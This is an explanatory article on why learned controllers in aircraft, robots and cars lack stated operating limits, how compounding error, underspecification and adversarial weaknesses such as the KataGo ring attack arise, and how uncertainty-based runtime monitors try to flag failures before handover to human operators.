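# Learned controllers with unstated operating limits, and the handover to human operators

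## Operating limits in designed and learned controllers

A controller is a device or program that keeps a machine or process doing what its operators want. It works in a loop. Sensors measure the current state, the controller computes a command, motors or valves carry it out, and the sensors measure the effect. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for robots. Autopilots and cruise control work the same way.

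Engineers can write a controller's rule themselves, usually from a model of the machine, and choose its constants and limits. Or they can have an algorithm fit the rule to recorded examples or find it by trial and error, often in a simulator. A controller made this second way is called a learned controller, or policy. Most learned controllers today are neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers.

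Every controller works only under some conditions. When those conditions end, a person often has to take over from the automation, which is called a handover. Operators can usually look up where a rule-based controller will need a handover, but they usually cannot do this for a learned controller.

### Two flight controllers

The GFC 500 is an autopilot for small aeroplanes. Garmin's *Airplane Flight Manual Supplement GFC 500 Autopilot with ESP* (2023) covers its use in the Cirrus SR20, a single-engine light aircraft, and lists the limits on one page. The pilot may engage the autopilot only between 70 and 190 knots, and never for takeoff or landing. The amount of fuel in the tanks may differ by at most 15 gallons. The pilot must switch the autopilot off below 200 feet above the ground on an approach, and below 800 feet at all other times. A later table adds that the autopilot disconnects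 if the nose goes more than 50 degrees above or below level or the wings bank more than 75 degrees. A pilot can read or work out all of these quantities in the cockpit, so one who sees the bank pass 60 degrees and keep increasing can tell that the autopilot is about to disconnect.

Pilots may misunderstand an autopilot even when its limits are published. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, reports that a team studying how design contributes to crew errors found insufficient wording in flight manuals about autopilots' capabilities and limitations. The team also found that some autopilots may attempt manoeuvres a pilot would not normally expect.

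Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, trained a neural network to do the innermost part of an autopilot's job on a Skywalker X8 drone. A pilot or navigation program supplies a desired roll angle (the tilt of the wings) and pitch angle (the tilt of the nose), and the controller sets the two movable surfaces on the wings fifty times a second to reach those angles. ArduPlane, an open-source autopilot that the researchers used for comparison, does this with a short formula. For roll, it multiplies the difference between the desired and actual angles by a constant to get a desired roll rate, then turns the error in that rate into a surface deflection, with a correction for airspeed. The network takes in 140 numbers, the last ten sets of fourteen measurements, and returns two deflections.

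In flight tests in Norway, the network followed its targets about as well as ArduPlane, apart from a steady offset. It did so even on a gusty day with a mean wind of about 12.5 metres per second, when the aircraft had a newly repaired wing.

Unlike Garmin's certified product, the drone controller was a research prototype, so nobody would expect it to come with a manual, and it would be hard to know what to put in one. The researchers give the ranges of starting conditions for the simulated flights, including airspeeds of 13 to 26 metres per second, rolls of up to 40 degrees either way and a steady wind of up to 15 metres per second. These ranges describe the network's training, not the limits of its performance. Simulated flights could stray well outside them, so the network also had practice there. And in the first field tests, early versions made the drone oscillate so badly that the team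 had to halve the network's commands to keep it in the air.

Those oscillations had never appeared in the simulator. The researchers first suspected that the simulator exaggerated the aircraft's natural damping, but correcting this helped only somewhat. They then raised the simulated delay between command and movement from 10 to 100 milliseconds, although they believed the true delay was far shorter than 100. The retrained network flew almost without oscillation. Whether the controller was flyable therefore depended on an assumption about timing that no pilot could have checked in flight.

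Bøhn and colleagues also varied the network's inputs one at a time to see how it responded. They found that, unlike ArduPlane, it had not learned to scale its commands with airspeed. They caution that this kind of analysis is limited because the network also uses past measurements.

Power grids show the same contrast. A conventional protective relay trips a circuit breaker when a measured quantity, such as current, crosses a threshold that an engineer can look up. In *Nested Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Protective Relays in Power Distribution Systems* (2019), a learned policy replaces the threshold and does far better on failure rates, speed and tolerance of changed operating conditions, but engineers lose a number they could read. This trade-off is not always necessary. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that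 where a usable model of the aircraft exists, engineers can design a stabilising controller directly and do not need to learn one.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, set out what developers should specify for a learned component, including assumptions about sensor quality, surroundings and delays, the conditions under which the output stays reliable, and an estimate of its uncertainty. They also want the component to return an explicit "unknown" when an assumption fails. Garmin's limitations page provides a fair amount of this information for the autopilot, while a neural network on its own comes with none of it.

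### Operating envelope and operational design domain

A controller's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which it performs acceptably. According to *Regularized Operating Envelope with Interpretability and Implementability Constraints* (2019), industry has no agreed definition, and the term often means the range of settings that optimises some business measure. For handovers, the envelope that matters is the controller's actual one, which exists whether or not anyone has measured it.

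A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developer declares it fit to operate. The term comes from the car industry. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and features of the road or traffic. The paper also points out that nobody can list every driving situation in such a domain.

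Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, adapt the idea to aircraft. They describe a domain by ranges of parameters for the environment (temperature, wind, ice), the aircraft's motion (altitude, speed, angles) and the health of its parts. In their example, designers declare a learned takeoff component fit for speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff. If the component was meant for them too, the declaration was wrong from the start, and the mistake is discovered only in service. The designers also have too little data on takeoffs below sea level, so they restrict the learned model inside the component to altitudes at or above sea level.

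A domain can include conditions outside the envelope, most easily when the developer leaves out a parameter that matters. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that fall inside a domain as described but would fall outside it if the description had one more parameter. The flight tests in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) suggest how obscure that parameter can be. The policy, which steered a drone towards a target, had trained on position data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, whereas earlier flight tests had supplied 10 to 20 updates a second. A developer who described this drone's domain by wind, speed and altitude would have left out the update rate. The policy also behaved unexpectedly after it reached a virtual target. Training runs ended at that point, but in the air the drone flew through the target and then manoeuvred aggressively to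 bring it back into view.

The envelope can also extend beyond the domain. In simulations reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2019), a learned controller stabilised a drone from more starting states than a conventional controller did, and it coped with severe wind and turbulence that were absent from its training. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Marquis and Farhood, 2026), some of the simulated policies handled patterns of actuator failure that were also absent from training. A developer who declared only the training conditions safe would have ruled out flights that these controllers could manage, at least in simulation. Rule-based controllers have such margins too. The pilot has to switch Garmin's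 autopilot off at 800 or 200 feet, but Garmin lists no automatic disconnect at those heights, so the autopilot would otherwise go on flying.

If the domain is too wide, operators rely on the controller where it fails, and if it is too narrow, they take over unnecessarily.

The edge of an operating envelope is not always sharp. Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flew a piloted aircraft with neural networks that adapted its controls in flight. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that, with faults in the control surfaces, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch response to occasional rolling oscillations in which the pilot's own corrections contributed to the motion. A developer could hardly have classed all control-surface faults as either inside or outside the envelope.

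### Silent failure and disengagement

When a controller leaves its operating envelope, it may keep acting wrongly without raising an alarm, which is called a silent failure. It may instead stop controlling, whether or not anyone is ready to take over. The moment it stops is called the disengagement. Garmin has a separate emergency procedure for each case.

After an abnormal autopilot disconnect, a red "AP" lights up on the display and a tone sounds until the pilot cancels it. The pilot clearly has to take over from the autopilot, but must do so at short notice. The aircraft may also be out of trim, so that the control yoke pulls hard in one direction as soon as the autopilot disconnects.

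The procedure for silent failure begins, "If the airplane deviates unexpectedly from the planned flight path". There may be no warning light or tone, so the pilot has to pay constant attention to notice the deviation. The pilot then has to grip the yoke, hold down the disconnect button, regain control and pull the autopilot's circuit breaker. Garmin warns against simply overpowering the autopilot, because the automatic trim then works against the pilot and builds up a large force. In its instructions for using an autopilot, the FAA asks pilots to check that the modes they selected are engaged and that the aircraft is following the desired track, and to be ready to fly by hand.

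A failure can be hard to notice even for someone who is watching. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that closes its gripper as commanded but doesn't secure a cup. A closed gripper doesn't prove that the grasp is secure, so someone needs separate evidence, such as touch sensor readings, to find out that the cup is still on the table.

A network like the one on the Skywalker drone cannot warn on its own that it is failing. It turns any 140 numbers, however unusual, into two deflections, and has no output for disengaging. In the Norwegian tests, the pilot could take control at any time with a switch, but had to recognize when this was necessary. For a learned controller to disengage or give a warning, engineers usually have to add a monitor, a separate process that watches the controller or the system it runs and raises an alarm or switches control. Rule-based systems have monitors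 too. The GFC 500's control panel contains its own motion sensors, which serve only to check the rest of the autopilot.

### Alarm outcomes and lead time

A monitor can produce four outcomes, two correct and two incorrect. Researchers usually count these outcomes over many rollouts, which are complete runs of a controller on a task.

| | The controller would have failed | The controller would have succeeded |
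|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| The monitor stays quiet | Miss | Correct silence |

A monitor's miss rate is the share of failures for which it raises no alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful runs in which it raises one. An operator can't judge from these two rates alone how likely an alarm is to be correct, because that also depends on how often the controller fails. In a hypothetical case, a controller fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, and its monitor has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The monitor catches 18 of the 20 failures but also raises 49 false alarms in the other 980 runs, so nearly three in four alarms are false. If the controller failed less often and the monitor's rates stayed the same, an even larger share of alarms would be false.

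The words "would have" in the table matter in practice because once somebody takes over from a controller in service, nobody can be sure whether the controller would have failed. In an experiment, researchers can let the run continue after the alarm and see how it ends.

The table also leaves out lead time, the interval between an alarm and the failure it predicts. An alarm a fifth of a second before a crash counts as a hit, though no driver could use it. Making a monitor more sensitive usually produces earlier alarms and fewer misses but more false alarms, so a low miss rate means little without the false alarm rate and the lead time. Lead time also depends on what counts as the failure. It is longer when measured to the moment an aircraft hits the ground than when measured to the last moment at which a pilot could have recovered.

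### Who receives control

Control can pass to a person on site, such as a pilot, a driver or an operator in a plant's control room. It can also pass to a remote operator, who is connected by a data link and sees only what the cameras and sensors provide. A third option is a backup controller that is simpler and better understood, and can keep the system safe. Switching to a backup controller is not a handover, because no person takes part, though a person may have to step in later.

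The division of driving between a car and its driver is usually described with a scale from the standards body SAE International. The scale, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5, full automation. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for handovers. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, and the person may stop watching but must respond to a request to take over. An earlier edition, since replaced, expected a level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request (SAE International, 2016). At level 4 the system must bring the car to a safe state itself if something goes wrong. The 2021 revision clarified the line between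 levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021).

According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vendor Autocrypt, a new UN framework for automated vehicles similarly separates features that need a person as fallback from features that do not, and requires a car to bring itself to a safe state if its user fails to respond. A draft UN Regulation on the approval of automated driving systems is not yet in force. It went to the contracting parties on 30 July 2026 and will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

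SAE's levels describe the roles a design assigns to the person and the machine, not how well either performs, so a driver who looks away at level 2 is still the driver. The roles determine who is supposed to catch a silent failure. At level 2 that is the driver, who should be watching the road. At level 3 the driver may be looking elsewhere, so the system has to detect an approaching operating limit early enough for a person to respond. If it misses one, the car can fail with nobody watching the road.

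## Why a learned controller's limits are not written down

Engineers who write a control rule usually decide where it applies as they write it, but training a controller includes no such step. Although publishing the training data would help, even someone with all of it could not determine the operating envelope directly from it.

### Training on averages

The simplest way to train a controller from examples is behaviour cloning. A person demonstrates a task, a program records the sensor readings and the person's action at each step, and a network learns to predict the action from the readings. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, describe training as picking the policy that maximises the sum, over all recorded steps, of the log probability it gives to the demonstrated action.

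Common situations dominate the sum of errors that training minimises, and rare ones hardly affect it. Situations missing from the data don't affect it at all, so the network's behaviour there is a by-product of how it fits everything else. Developers usually test the network on examples held back from the same data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) points out that a good score on that test supports a promise about average performance on future data of the same kind. That promise doesn't cover other kinds of data or any particular case.

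Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a household robot that learns ten chores. If engineers train it for the best average performance, it may get worse at sweeping in exchange for a larger gain in loading dishwashers. The engineers see a high average, but the robot works poorly for a customer who mostly wants the floor swept. This can happen even if nothing in the customer's home is new to the robot. Sinha and colleagues add that a model can predict badly on rare inputs even when the training and operating conditions have the same distribution, because a finite data set contains too few examples of such inputs.

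A network can also learn to depend on something that goes with the right answer only in its training data. A robot might recognise a pan partly by the kitchen behind it and then fail when the pan is on a sofa. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Testing on held-out images does not reveal such a dependence if those images have the same marks.

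### No simple boundary around the data

A developer can declare a controller fit only for conditions "inside" its training data when the controller takes in two or three measured quantities, but this is harder for a neural controller, which often takes in hundreds or thousands.

In geometry, a point is usually considered "inside" a data set if it lies within the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every data point. In two dimensions, the hull's outline is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of any realistic data set. They cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball, a new point almost surely lands outside the hull as the number of dimensions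 d grows, unless the data set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points.

The network on the Skywalker drone took 140 numbers as input. For d = 140, the formula gives about 8 × 10^18 points. Collecting that many at fifty readings a second would take more than five billion years of flying. This is only illustrative, because the theorem describes a mathematical limit and a drone's readings are strongly correlated. But correlation helps less than one might expect. Balestriero and colleagues found that even data lying along a single curve need exponentially many samples if the curve bends through many dimensions.

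The researchers also ran real photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with about a million training images, through a trained network and looked at some of the 512 numbers it computes for each picture. With ten of those numbers, 90 per cent of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26 per cent with twenty numbers and 1 per cent with thirty.

Networks nevertheless classify many such images correctly, so being outside the hull doesn't predict failure. A controller that disengaged whenever it left the hull would hardly ever run. Checking each quantity against its own range, as in the Garmin manual, is too permissive. Suppose a drone's controller was trained on steep banks in calm air and level flight in strong wind. A steep bank in strong wind is within both ranges, but the controller was never trained on it. Engineers therefore tend to use graded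 novelty scores instead of a fixed boundary.

### Compounding error

A controller's commands also change what it will see next. If a cloned driving policy steers slightly too far to the left, the camera shows the road from a position the human driver was never in, and the policy is more likely to make another mistake there. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such errors compound and derived a bound on the damage. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the bound.

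Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step has a cost of at most 1. In the situations the expert visits, the policy picks a wrong action with an average probability of ε per step. The policy stays in those situations until its first mistake because it acts as the expert would, so the chance that it makes any mistake during the run is at most Tε. In the worst case, it never returns to those situations and picks a wrong action at every remaining step, which adds at most T to the total cost. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

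With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most 0.1 and the cost is at most 100, so the bound on expected cost is 10. If the controller recovered at once from every mistake, each would add only 1 to the cost, and the expected cost would be 0.1. On the Skywalker drone, which received fifty commands a second, 100 steps would last two seconds. At 1,000 steps, or twenty seconds, the bound is uninformative because it reaches 1,000, the maximum possible cost for a run of that length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore caps the bound at the length of the run.

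Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. Here u is the most harm that a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is smaller where mistakes are easier to correct, for example on a wide, empty road. To use this bound, the developer has to measure ε in the situations that the policy itself gets into. In their method, DAgger, the developer lets the policy run, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data.

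The quadratic bound is a worst case that some problems reach, but theorists disagree about how typical those problems are. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that behaviour cloning can keep growth proportional to T without further help from the expert. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the type of network trained can represent the expert's policy exactly. Training must also use a logarithmic penalty, which is large when the policy gives a low probability to the demonstrated action. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not widen as the runs got longer.

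Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such results need a precision that an imitator can reach when copying a chess move but not when copying a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. They construct control problems in which the machine damps out disturbances by itself and the expert behaves smoothly, and prove that any smooth, deterministic imitator can still make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run. More complicated policies can avoid this growth, as can simple ones if the demonstrations are varied enough. If the machine itself amplifies disturbances, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth.

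Lazzati and colleagues report that nearly every large robot-training effort since 2023 uses action chunking, one of these more complicated designs. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before taking another observation. The researchers find that chunking reduces compounding error, but in many settings a policy that picks one action at a time from an older observation performs as well.

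Action chunking doesn't remove the problem. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to a robot's action in many different states and measured whether its effect grew or shrank. Across twelve simulated or benchmark manipulation tasks, the effect rarely showed clear shrinkage. Growth was common among the states where the measurement was conclusive, and letting the policy observe again and replan seldom turned growth into shrinkage. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the measurement was inconclusive in many states.

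Compounding error makes limits hard to state even when the starting conditions are known. Two runs can begin in the same state and end differently because of one early error. The cause of a failure may also occur well before anyone notices the failure. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study cases in which safety drivers took over from robotaxis. They give this delay as one reason why simply retraining a policy on the moments before a takeover doesn't reliably improve it.

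### Underspecification

Even a complete description of the training data and method would not determine a learned controller's operating limits. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Which of these models the procedure returns depends on arbitrary details.

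One such detail is the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained models with the same design and data, changing only details like the seed. These models had nearly the same held-out scores. The researchers then ran stress tests, which probe a particular property that the ordinary test misses. A stress test might compare performance between groups of patients, add noise to photographs, or change a detail of an input that shouldn't affect the output and check whether it does.

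The models' performance fell by different amounts on the stress tests. If the tests had merely been harder, all the models would have lost about the same amount. D'Amour and colleagues found these differences in every application they examined, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, using production-quality systems.

None of those systems was a controller, so the experiments don't measure how far the operating limits of two equally good policies would differ. But the same reasoning applies to behaviour cloning, which trains and tests a network in the same way. With behaviour cloning, compounding error could also widen a small difference between two policies over a run. A developer who picks the policy with the best test score may be choosing between different sets of operating limits without knowing it. Retraining can change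 the limits for the same reason.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases like the ink marks on skin lesions, where the best possible score on the training data required relying on the marks, so every model trained on that data would tend to do so. With underspecification, a model without the flaw would have scored just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favoured it. They propose writing down the behaviour that an application requires and testing for it directly, which helps only with requirements that somebody has thought of.

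### Holes inside the envelope

The envelope can have holes as well as a blurred edge, and the clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a program that learned Go largely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

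The attacking program won by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, not by playing Go well. KataGo then failed to detect that the ring itself was about to be captured. Strong human players learned to use the same attack without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

Every position in these games was legal, and the board, rules and input format were the ones KataGo had trained on. An operational design domain written in those terms would therefore not have excluded the losing games. A record of victories over professionals did not indicate that KataGo could lose this way either.

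KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against newly discovered attacks, and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood freshly trained adversaries, most of which found new versions of the same ring attack.

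An opponent searched for this weakness. A robot dealing only with weather and traffic might run for years without encountering a comparable one by chance. The Go results therefore show that an extremely capable policy can have such weaknesses, but they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary machine would encounter one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation (Agia, 2026), describes a milder version in robots. A policy can be within its training distribution but in a part where it has had too little experience to be reliable, and the change that takes it there may be too small for a person to notice.

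### Unusual inputs and system failures

In most machines, only some components are learned. Sinha and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether an input is new to one component from the question of whether the whole system will fail. Their example is a delivery drone with a learned object detector. The drone will probably complete its delivery if the detector misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar species, but it may crash if the detector misses a nearby tree, even though the bird may well be the more unusual input.

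The danger of a missed obstacle also depends on the drone's speed and the timing of the misses. At high speed, missing an obstacle in a single image can make it impossible to avoid. At low speed the drone may get several more chances to detect it, but these help less when the detector's errors are correlated, as they often are. Engineers typically train a detector on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of conditions, but on any one trip the drone meets mostly one kind. A detector that is poor at night will be poor in image after image, and several misses in a row can do damage that the same number of scattered misses would not.

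The rest of the system can also push a learned component outside the range of its training data. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone whose model of other aircraft comes from slow, cautious test flights. If the drone then uses this model to fly aggressively, the other aircraft react in ways that the data don't include, and the model becomes dangerously inaccurate. Checking the model's accuracy on the test flights would not reveal this problem.

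To state the drone's operating envelope, one therefore has to know the detector's limits and also how an error travels through planning and control, how fast the drone is moving and what the backup can do. For the same reason, an alarm that reports only unusual inputs will raise some false alarms and miss some failures, however well it detects those inputs.

Records of handovers do not reliably show a controller's limits either. Zhou and colleagues collected 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, and note that some had nothing to do with a failing policy, because drivers sometimes take over casually. To sort them, they trained a model to generate the movements of other road users that the policy had met before. They then searched each recording for the first movement that the model was very unlikely to produce, such as a cyclist rushing across an intersection. If they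 found none, they classed the takeover as casual. The method can locate a limit after the car has reached it. But it would misclassify a failure in a familiar situation as casual, because it defines the cause of a failure as an unfamiliar movement.

### Whether more data pushes the limits far enough out

Many roboticists hope that if a policy trains on enough homes, roads and objects, operators will encounter its limits so rarely that they hardly need to know what those limits are.

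There is some support for this. Sinha and colleagues report that larger models trained on larger and more diverse data often improve performance under new conditions the most. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that sufficiently spread-out demonstrations keep compounding error small even for simple behaviour cloning, at least when the expert's own control is stable. Experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), which varied how many actions a policy carries out before it takes a new observation, point the same way. If compounding error is the main problem, longer sequences should help, because the policy has fewer occasions to react to its own mistakes. This effect was clear with only 100 demonstrations, but with more data, compounding error explained much less of the difference.

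Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 kilometres per disengagement for automated vehicles on roads in the United States. This suggests that the vehicles handle common situations on their routes well. The figure is hard to interpret as a measure of their operating limits, because companies choose where their cars drive and a car can fail without a disengagement.

Generalist robots are much further from that point. The most capable run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Companies and laboratories take models already trained on large amounts of internet data and train them further on demonstrations of many tasks. According to Agia, in early 2026 these models were still highly sensitive to the shape, position and appearance of objects, to lighting, and to the wording of the instruction. He considers some of the resulting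 failures difficult or impossible for designers to anticipate.

Agia argues that more data and better pretraining will not be enough, because everyday surroundings vary endlessly and keep changing, so every deployed robot eventually meets a situation it handles badly. Agia does not measure how often this happens, so "eventually" could mean once a week or once in twenty years. A rare failure may be quite acceptable for a robot that folds clothes. The case for relying on more data and pretraining is therefore stronger than Agia allows when failures do little harm, but it is weaker when a single failure can kill.

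The kind of data matters as much as the amount. Sinha and colleagues warn that adding records from normal operation may do little for extremely rare failures, because most of the new records resemble the old ones. KataGo played an enormous number of games against itself without learning to handle the ring attack, and it remained vulnerable to variations even after training on examples of the attack.

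A controller that works in a wider range of conditions also comes without a description of that range. If it fails once a year instead of once a week, its operator has fewer failures to deal with, but fewer from which to learn where the limits are.

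## Measuring a controller's uncertainty while it runs

Nobody can write down a learned controller's limits in advance, so many monitors try to estimate how far to trust it while it runs. They compute a score from what the controller observes or the actions it proposes, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most of these scores need only recordings of normal operation, unlike detectors that learn from recorded failures.

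### Noise and lack of data

Suppose a driving network learned from people who turned left at a fork half the time and right the other half. The camera image doesn't show which way the driver wants to go, so more recordings of the fork wouldn't make the network any surer. The same network is unsure on a snow-covered road because its training data contain no snow, and recordings of snow would help. Researchers call the uncertainty at the fork aleatoric (from noise) and the uncertainty in the snow epistemic (from lack of knowledge). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link the growing interest in this distinction to safety requirements.

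Only epistemic uncertainty can indicate that a controller is leaving the conditions it learned from. The fork is well inside the operating envelope, and either turn is fine, yet the network's prediction there is very spread out. A monitor that measured total uncertainty would raise an alarm at every fork. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly notes that someone who collects new examples wherever total uncertainty is high may end up with many examples of noise and learn little from them.

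The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the controller's inputs. If engineers give the driving network the planned route as an extra input, the choice at the fork stops looking random. But the network now needs examples of each route at each kind of junction, and it may have few of them. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the general trade-off, in which an added input can separate cases that used to overlap but also creates more empty space between the data points. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), whether an uncertainty counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

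*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) compared several ways of separating uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to lack of data. It found that the two estimates affect each other, although in theory the noise should not depend on the model. So a score meant to measure lack of data usually picks up some noise as well.

### Disagreement between networks

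The most direct way to measure lack of data is to train several networks on the same recordings, with different random starting values, and compare their outputs. The outputs should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, because each network generalizes differently. This score, called ensemble disagreement, is the variance or standard deviation of the networks' outputs for a given controller observation.

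In the following invented example, five networks steer a car through a bend that requires 10 degrees to the left. Positive numbers mean left.

| Situation | Five outputs (degrees) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 10.0 | 0.14 |
| Snow covers the road | −12, −4, 3, 9, 14 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| Roadworks, with old markings that run straight on | −0.2, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.14 |

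With an alarm threshold of 2 degrees, the monitor correctly raises an alarm in the snow and not on the ordinary day. At the roadworks, all five networks follow the old markings off the road. Their disagreement is exactly the same as on the ordinary day, so no threshold could separate the two cases.

The networks agree at the roadworks because following a bright line worked in every recording they were trained on. As with the ink marks on the skin lesions, relying on the wrong cue improved performance on the training data, so all the networks are likely to do it, and adding more networks does not help. Disagreement between networks reveals uncertainty only where the training data are consistent with more than one action.

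Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but for this score they leave it on, run the same observation through the network many times and measure how much the answers vary. This avoids training several networks, but the original network needs dropout layers, and the repeated runs take time. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives 10 to 50 runs per input as the usual number and describes that as too slow for safety-critical real-time systems. At fifty commands a second, the Skywalker drone would need 500 to 2,500 runs a second, which is feasible for a small network but not for a large robot model. *MarMot* (2023),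 which used an ensemble of ten driving networks as a comparison for its own monitor, puts the runtime overhead of ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout at about the same level.

Both methods have worked well for simulated lane keeping. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) applied them to networks that steer from a camera image, using more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures. Conditions such as night and snow caused some of the failures, and faults deliberately introduced into the networks caused others. Both methods predicted most failures several seconds ahead, and the ensembles did so with no false alarms. They also caught 6 to 15 per cent more failures than two earlier monitors. One of those, SelfOracle, tries to reconstruct the camera image and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an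 unfamiliar scene.

Lane keeping suits this kind of score because at most moments there is only one right steering angle, so disagreement usually means the controller hasn't learned it. A robot arm can often do a task in several equally good ways, so disagreement may only reflect a choice among them. Large robot policies are also expensive to train and store in several copies, so some researchers try to estimate the disagreement from one trained network. They work out how much the weights in its final layer could change without noticeably worsening the fit to the training data, and then how much those changes would alter the robot's actions.

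Such estimates can be wrong because of how they are computed. Many robot policies plan a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in small steps. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, prove that the uncertainty given by an existing method, BayesDiff, shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. BayesDiff in effect treats the network's weights as redrawn at each step, so their errors largely cancel, whereas a real network keeps the same weights throughout. In a two-dimensional example with 100 steps, BayesDiff gave one forty-sixth of the variance the researchers obtained by running 4,000 versions of the network. Their corrected method came within 1 per cent of that variance.

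A second problem is feature collapse. The final layer may keep only the information needed to choose a movement, and so represent two quite different scenes in the same way. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues reduce this by feeding the policy's earlier, richer description of the scene into the uncertainty estimate.

### Novelty of the observation

Other scores measure how unusual the observation is, without using the actions. Most use the observation's embedding, a list of perhaps 64 to 512 numbers into which the policy compresses its camera images. The embedding tends to leave out details that don't matter for the task, such as a slight flicker in the light.

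One such score estimates how likely the embedding is. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train a separate network to transform embeddings from successful runs into standard random noise, then apply it to each new embedding. For a familiar observation, the result should look like that noise, with a squared length close to the number of values in the embedding, for example about 128 for 128 values. A much larger squared length means the observation is unlikely. They call this score logpZO. They noticed that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on what the cameras showed.

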